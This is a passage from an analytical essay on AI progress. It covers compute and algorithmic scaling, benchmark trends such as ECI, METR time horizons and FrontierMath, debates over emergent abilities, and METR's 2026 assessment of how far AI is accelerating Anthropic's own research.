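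The finding weakens Ord's claim that better algorithms only make the same poor scaling a few times cheaper, since the transformer changed the scaling exponent. It also makes the effects of money and ideas harder to separate. Some discoveries may help little until a developer can use them at large scale, in which case slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But the transformer dates from 2017, and most of the other innovations in the study showed little dependence on scale, so it is unclear how far this applies to recent progress.

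Forecasts that assume methods will stay the same tend to become outdated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version only 90%, so halving the failure rate would cost a thousand times as much. By the time CSET published this estimate, people had already beaten both scores by finding cleverer ways to use existing models.

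### Kaplan's statement on Claude

In the December 2026 statement that contained the loss figures for OpenAI's models, Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

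GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 is only five times as much. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 36 ECI points more than GPT-4. If it used the full 10^26 operations (Kaplan did not give figures for individual models), the extra compute would account for about six of those points by Ho and colleagues' k. Gaining the other 30 in a little over three years would imply that algorithmic efficiency rose about tenfold a year, which is faster than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but well within their range.

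"Algorithms" here includes better training data, reinforcement learning (whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure), and training models to reason at length before they answer. Users pay for that reasoning with every answer, so some of the capability that seems to come free with better algorithms makes the model more expensive to run.

Finding better algorithms costs money too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers have to test their ideas on real models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate about 90 times higher. This spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as final training runs, so the total can rise very quickly even if a company limits the compute used for each finished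 model. Over the same period, Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 121 to at least 162, or about six points for every doubling of spending.

Economists have seen something similar in other industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat progress as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves, and find that the amount each achieves usually falls. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to maintain the same growth.

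If AI works the same way, steady algorithmic progress needs steadily growing research budgets, and some of the gains Kaplan attributes to algorithms depended on the same boom in spending. Progress would then slow if budgets stopped growing, even if researchers still had plenty of ideas. The comparison can't show how quickly, because Bloom and colleagues measured decades of work by people, whereas AI research also needs chips, and AI systems now do some of the work.

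### Spending and capability since 2022

The table below compares investment by the four largest American builders of data centres with training compute and the best ECI scores.

| Year | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Compute of the largest known training run among that year's models | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 (PaLM) | No reliable score |
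| 2023 | About $150 billion | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | About $230 billion | 4 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 142.7 (o1) |
| 2025 | About $400 billion | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 2026 | About $650 billion, as planned in February | Most Claude models under 10^26 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, up to August) |

The capital expenditure figures are rounded, and most of the compute figures are outside estimates. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index. The 2022 cell has no score because Epoch AI warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are highly uncertain.

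The best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024, or about seven points for every $100 billion the four companies invested that year. In 2025 it rose by 12.4 points, or about three per $100 billion. From the end of 2025 to August 2026 it rose by 7.4 points, which is less than two per $100 billion if the companies spread their planned 2026 spending evenly over the year.

The scaling law predicts falling returns, but the result also depends on the units. At the original rate of about five points per doubling of the time horizon, the 12.4 points gained in 2025 would lengthen the tasks a model can handle by a factor of about 5.6, while capital expenditure rose by a factor of only 1.7. Measured in hours of human work per dollar, returns improved about threefold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like a temperature scale, where each degree always means the same amount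 of extra heat. If he is right, the table can't show whether a dollar buys more or less capability than it used to.

It also can't show how much of the improvement came from the money. Capital expenditure pays for warehouses, search engines and advertising as well as AI, and a new data centre can take years to lead to a better model. GPT-4 had the best score of 2023, but OpenAI finished training it in the summer of 2022, so investment in 2023 didn't contribute to that score. Total investment was flat in 2023, while the largest training run grew twentyfold. The biggest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly below the 147.5 that OpenAI's o3-pro scored a month earlier.

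Two series that both rise over time will be strongly correlated whatever the cause. Waymo's weekly rides grew eightfold between May 2024 and February 2026 while the ECI also rose, but nobody thinks the rides improved AI models. A better test is whether capability rises faster in years when spending also rises faster, but the table has only two complete yearly changes in the best score. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models is stronger evidence that compute improves capability, because the models in each generation differed in compute but not in method.

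AI companies' success can also lead them to spend more on computing power. OpenAI has published two charts in which its compute and its revenue both triple each year, and presents them as evidence that compute brings in revenue. Ord doubts this in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), because tripling compute would have to triple revenue year after year, despite changes in technology, prices and competition. He thinks growing revenue more likely determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. The same may be true of the industry as a whole, since better models attract investors, whose money pays for more data centres.

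### The cost of running models

The scaling law covers only training. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users. Ord's more recent *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, a user has to pay for that extra reasoning on every hard question.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a high-school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord also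 recalls an early version of o3 that ran up huge computing costs on a puzzle his ten-year-old could solve. Hiring a person online to solve it would have cost less than $5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply, accepts that hard tasks often need long and expensive reasoning but questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points. The methods have probably also improved since o1. In one study, at much smaller scale, a newer form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks it couldn't have done before with any amount of reasoning.

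The reply's main point is that once a model can do something, developers quickly find cheaper ways to do it. They train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models write in) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 charges more per token, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is still a rate of more than fivefold a year.

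Other estimates of the fall in price are similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold of this to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch now considers those figures weak evidence, partly because they leave out reasoning models and partly because developers can train small models to do well on popular tests.

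Suppose using the first AI able to do a certain job costs $50,000, and customers would pay only $500. If the price falls tenfold a year, they have to wait two years; if it falls fivefold, almost three. High running costs would then delay the spread of a new ability by a few years, which matters fairly little over a decade. The wait could be longer in practice, because models below a certain size may be unable to do complicated work, and small models trained to imitate large ones are more likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks.

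Part of Ord's argument holds even if prices fall. The price of last year's abilities can drop while the cost of this year's best results keeps rising, and anyone who needs the best model has to pay that higher cost. That includes developers when they use their newest models for research. Ord also accepts that the spending may be worthwhile. A small improvement can be very valuable if it lets a model take over a job, and revenue may grow faster than any technical score.

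He forecasts that compute will matter about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. In February 2026 he expected little slowing that year, because developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The index was still on its earlier trend in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against a projected 162, but his main prediction is about later years.

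Poor scaling also leaves room for a sudden jump in capability. People learn to reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, so far more efficient ways of learning must be possible. Ord suggests that someone might discover one and immediately use it in data centres built for today's less efficient methods. Under Ho and colleagues' value of k, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would add about 18 ECI points at once, more than the index rose in all of 2024.

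## Has measured capability risen smoothly?

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took the top ECI score in March 2023, with 126.2, and held it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points in February 2024. METR's time horizons show a similar lull. The longest 50% horizon rose from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 8.6 minutes that November, then stayed there until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024. Progress then sped up, although anyone studying either record in the spring of 2024 could reasonably have concluded that it was slowing.

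Epoch AI first measured the change with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had the best score when they came out. It fitted a line with a single bend to those 17 scores, and the fit was closest with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and by 15.5 points a year after it. When Epoch repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold in nine in ten of the results, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's horizons showed a 40% speed-up, starting in October 2024.

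### Telling a bend from a jump

One equation can describe both a bend and a jump:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T) + d × J

Here t is time, T is the date of the break, and J is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old rate of progress is b, the change in that rate is c, and the size of any jump is d. In a pure acceleration, c is positive and d is zero; in a pure discontinuity, c is zero and d is positive.

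Extra terms can only improve the fit to existing data, so Epoch used two standard criteria that penalise each added term. The more lenient criterion favoured the bent line over a straight line by 13.5 to 1, and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1. That is decent evidence from 17 data points, but it compares a bend only with a straight line. Epoch required the two halves of the bent line to meet, which fixes d at zero, so the calculation could not have found a jump.

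Epoch AI dropped that requirement in its April 2026 report, fitting one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch found both a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep as that of ordinary models on the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests.

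In Epoch's September 2026 data, the trend line for ordinary models rises by about 6 points a year on the ECI, and the line for reasoning models by 14. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher (137.3 against 132.6), a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' rate.

A jump would also explain why the first analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. Even the late end of its range fell in August. If the two lines from the September data are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to steepen well before the reasoning models arrive in order to reach their scores.

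Still, the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for a jump. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, twice as wide as the supposed jump. Several smoothly steepening curves also predicted later scores nearly as well as the pair of lines did. Since September 2024, the best public scores have stayed close to a straight line, with 13 successive records up to June 2026.

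### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The timing suggests that reasoning models were the cause, but within the same few months developers began using much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users became able to apply more computing power to each answer. Epoch's data can't show how much each change contributed.

The three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, which may help explain the acceleration. A single straight line best fits the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. However,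 the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

METR's latest tasks also show a divide between work a computer can check and work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both models, the two highest on the ECI, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. These results show how good models are at such work, but not how fast they are improving. Finding out whether progress on work that needs judgement has also sped up would require giving the same tasks to models from 2023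 and 2024.

### Time horizons at the top of the test

METR's record shows the same speed-up, measured in human working time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The long-run doubling time is between six and seven months, but for recent models it has been about four. The table shows how uncertain the estimates became as horizons grew. The first three rows use METR's original tasks and the last two its larger set.

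| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

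To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. It had plenty of both for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its results gave little evidence of where its ability ends. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes that its estimated horizon of 12 hours was double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

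The estimated horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview is compatible with a doubling every four months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 17 in the two months between the two models. It is also compatible with much faster growth, because METR's tasks could not set a reliable upper limit. The result still set off talk of AI "taking off", as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes.

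Changes to the test can also look like progress. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% while its estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell. This made the recent trend steeper, though the models hadn't changed. At the pace of recent years, horizons take almost three months to grow by 55%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected those for earlier models less.

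Longer tasks make the estimates more precise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 originally ran from under two hours to more than 20. By October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gave it as 2.7 to 10.4 hours, though the estimate itself had barely changed. In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

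### Do new abilities appear without warning?

The argument over sudden abilities is older than either of these measures. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, even as their training compute grew many times over, but accuracy rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted that the large one would fail.

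Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. The arithmetic is the same as for the 32-step network attack. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, raising a model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 90% to 99% raises its score from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. When the Stanford team gave partial credit for GPT-3's sums, the curve rose smoothly. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also produced "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

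This explains the graphs convincingly but removes only part of the surprise. An accountant who uses a model to add up invoices needs every digit to be right, so the harsh score is the relevant one. The smooth score is also useful in a forecast only if it is found in advance. In 2024 Schaeffer and another group of colleagues showed that this is hard even for multiple-choice tests, because a forecaster has to predict how much probability a larger model will give to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

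Other work suggests some thresholds are real. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and compared them at equal pretraining loss. On some tests, including school-level word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

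Forecasters may still get some warning before models gain a new ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, and the models began to succeed at it at a smaller scale than they otherwise would have. The size of that shift helped predict the scale at which models without the extra training would succeed. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so this gives roughly a year's notice.

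### How a steady index can produce sudden results

Benchmark scores can rise suddenly for a related reason. Under the ECI's formula, if capability rises in a straight line, a benchmark's percentage score follows an S-shaped curve. The score's logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises in a straight line. A score of 5% has a logit of −2.9, 50% has 0, and 95% has 2.9.

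FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, many of them research-level. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Scores made similar jumps on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The later scores on both are for GPT-6.2 Astra and come from the organisation ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi.

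| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Months | Rise in logit | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, revised version (September 2026) | 14 | 6.65 | 0.47 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3%, standard setup (November 2026) | 8 | At least 5.4 | At least 0.68 |

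If the logit of the record FrontierMath score had risen by the same amount every month, the score would have gone from 5% to 22% in the first three and a half months, then to 59%, 89% and 98% at the end of the next three periods of the same length. Equal gains in capability would have added 17 percentage points, then 38, 29 and 9. The actual path was less even. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record with 31% in January 2026, when the steady path would have been at 48%, so most of the improvement came later.

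General capability did not jump in September. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166. The trend that Epoch had fitted to reasoning models up to June was at 165.3 at the start of September and 166.4 at the start of October. So although the model nearly completed FrontierMath, its ECI score was almost exactly on trend.

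The fit is weaker for mathematics alone. Between July 2025 and September 2026 the best ECI score rose by 18.5 points, so FrontierMath's logit rose by about 0.36 per point. The figure for ARC-AGI, the original puzzle test, is about 0.20. Either FrontierMath is an unusually steep test, or models improved faster at mathematics than in general. Lee's breakdown gives some support to the second explanation, since GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software engineering index. FrontierMath's revision also matters, because removing faulty questions would raise the highest possible score. With about 50 problems in the tier, one more wrong answer from the top-scoring model would have cut the logit by 0.6, nearly a tenth of the whole rise.

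Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fastest, partly because of how they are calculated. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a model makes, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Models could therefore have improved a good deal early on while still scoring under 1%. Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than on the standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for the earlier model, a figure that clearly doesn't belong on the same curve as the standard results. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, so the rise doesn't depend on one company's model.

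There is also a reason to distrust the ECI's smoothness. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that such indices may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to benchmarks. An index made of tests that last only a year or two may be poor at detecting a jump. The same post redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and finds that a jump followed by a steeper slope fits about as well as a bend.

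### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The most striking results came after FrontierMath had stopped being useful. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which used a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. The next day OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional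 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Measured by famous problems solved per year, this is plainly a discontinuity, since AI had solved almost none before. But counting theorems is a very harsh measure, because a proof with one gap that nobody can fill counts for nothing, however good the rest is. The October refutations show how small the difference between success and failure can be. One of them refuted the assumption that no method could bring a certain exponent below 2, using a method that brings it down to 1.9992. The gain is negligible for practical computing, but many other results depended on that assumption.

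Repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving a theorem on each try, 1,000 tries give it a 1% chance of at least one proof. If a later model's chance per try is 1 in 1,000, the same number of tries gives it a 63% chance. At FrontierMath's average pace, the odds improve a hundredfold in about ten months. Mathematics also had a stock of unsolved problems accumulated over more than a century. A model that becomes good enough to solve one of them can probably solve others of similar difficulty, so the first successes would come in a burst.

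For publicly available models, recent results are so far better explained by steady progress crossing a threshold than by a sudden jump in capability. GPT-6 Astra was on the ECI's trend line when it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then came up with the main ideas for a faster way to find the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. This explanation is much less certain for the internal models behind several of the biggest proofs, because no public index includes them. Those models could be a few months ahead on the same trend line or well above it.

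Scores for those models, with the dates when training finished, would do much to settle the question. Epoch's trend reaches 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175. A score far above 175 would be strong evidence of a jump, or at least of a new acceleration. A score near 169 would count against a jump in general capability, though the mathematics index would need a separate check.

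A more direct test would give older models the same open problems, number of attempts and computing budget as the latest ones. If progress had been steady, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol should occasionally solve the easier problems and get partway through others, with success rates rising from one model to the next. A long run of complete failures followed by frequent success would point to something new in the latest models. The companies would also have to publish their failed attempts, since a list of solved problems doesn't show how many a model tried.

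## Is money or AI itself behind the speed-up of 2026?

Outsiders can't score the internal models behind the autumn's proofs, but METR has seen scores for several of Anthropic's internal models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that most of the speed-up comes from the company's own use of AI.

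Taken at face value, this means that AI drove the speed-up more than investment did. But the AI that helps with research runs on expensive chips that investors pay for, so the two explanations overlap.

### What METR saw

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code written and the cost of running AI agents. METR also read internal staff surveys and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

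METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, which relied on redacted evidence, and tell readers that they did. METR concedes, in text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

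Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### Twice as fast as what?

The main evidence METR could publish is a series of scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

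Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it covers Anthropic's progress as a whole, while the interval covers only the scores.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, someone could have argued that Claude Mythos was a one-off step and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

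Toby Ord makes a similar argument about the full set of scores. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the fitted line allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if scores used to rise by ten points a year, both METR's reading and Ord's could give a gain of 19 points in the first year. METR's gain would come from faster growth alone, while Ord's would combine 14 points of growth with a five-point jump. In the second year, scores would rise by another 19 points on METR's reading and 14 on Ord's.

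The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is some reason to prefer METR's figure to Ord's, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check how strong it is.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. The best public score from any company has risen at a nearly steady pace since September 2024, and that pace did not double in October 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. If a company starts eight points behind a field that gains 14 points a year, and draws level in a year, it gains 22 points without moving the frontier any faster. METR lists Anthropic's unusually low growth between 2023 and 2025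 among the reasons its own estimate may be too high. Another possibility is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with other companies against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His check makes catching up a less likely explanation for the whole speed-up, but public data can't show how good the unreleased models are.

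All these figures are for well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. According to the Associated Press story on NewsBreak, METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The index could also be too low. Rodriguez cites METR as observing that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

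### How METR credits AI with 80%

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but that growth would have to accelerate enormously to make the line steeper. Suppose a developer's scores rise by ten ECI points a year while its training compute grows fourfold. At nine points for every tenfold rise in compute, doubling the yearly gain in scores with compute alone would require training compute to grow about fiftyfold a year. This does not refute Ord's argument, because a single large run can lift one model without any lasting change in the growth of compute.

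According to Rodriguez, METR thinks a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but doubts that any of them could have sustained it for a year. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

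The evidence left in the public version is mostly about timing and researchers' impressions. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas and they saw early signs of Claude doing major research by itself.

The timing is less convincing as evidence that AI caused the speed-up than it first appears. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development as late as February 2026, four months after the line steepened. Before then, AI could have contributed only as an assistant. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It also found that AI still helps mainly by assisting people.

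Many researchers had expected a smaller effect. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had predicted that progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

### Splitting the credit between AI and compute

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects that training compute isn't the only compute that matters. Anthropic's AI agents write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. This work runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. Every leading lab has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. The essay compares this to early smiths using iron to make more iron. AI does contribute to its own improvement, but the pace is limited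 by how much compute its owners can pay for.

A formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, can divide the credit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a version of it for AI research:

rate of progress = L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, including the work AI does, and K is research compute. Both start at 1. The exponents are assumptions for this example. With these values, 10% more labour speeds up progress by 5.4%, and 10% more compute speeds it up by 4.4%.

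Suppose progress has doubled and METR is right that AI-assisted research accounts for 80% of the speed-up. Measured on a logarithmic scale, as with effective compute, AI-assisted research made progress 2^0.8 or 1.74 times as fast, and everything else made it 2^0.2 or 1.15 times as fast. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the help it got from AI, labour and compute both rose 1.74-fold. Labour then accounts for 55% of the 80%, or 44% of the whole speed-up, and compute accounts for the other 36%.

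The assumption that compute rises in step with AI help may be wrong for 2026, though it is plausible because agents need chips to run on and more ideas mean more experiments. If every lab wants more chips at once, prices rise and the same budget buys fewer. Labs are also slow to move chips between uses, since they have promised some to customers and reserved others for training. In either case, compute would have risen less than labour, and labour would have to account for more of the 80%.

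| What happened to research compute | Rise in compute | Rise in labour needed | Share of speed-up from labour | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rose in step with labour | 1.74-fold | 1.74-fold | 44% | 36% |
| The budget rose 1.74-fold, but chips cost 20% more | 1.45-fold | 2.02-fold | 56% | 24% |
| It did not rise | None | 2.74-fold | 80% | 0% |

The true rises were probably larger than those in the table, because the formula leaves out the tendency of discoveries to get harder. METR cites this tendency as one reason it would have found a large acceleration surprising before seeing the evidence.

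Whether to attribute the part of the speed-up that came from more compute to money or to AI depends on why the compute grew. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI let each researcher make use of them, AI caused the purchase, though investors or customers still had to pay for it. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, money was the cause. Better models also help raise the money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

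On the assumptions in the first row of the table, AI labour alone would have made progress only about 1.36 times as fast if research compute had stayed at its old level. The 80% therefore doesn't mean Anthropic would have kept most of the speed-up if its budget had stopped growing. Investment still matters a great deal, even if METR is right about the cause.

### Why a twelvefold gain for staff doesn't mean twelvefold progress

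Anthropic employees report far larger effects than METR does. According to the Indian Express, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

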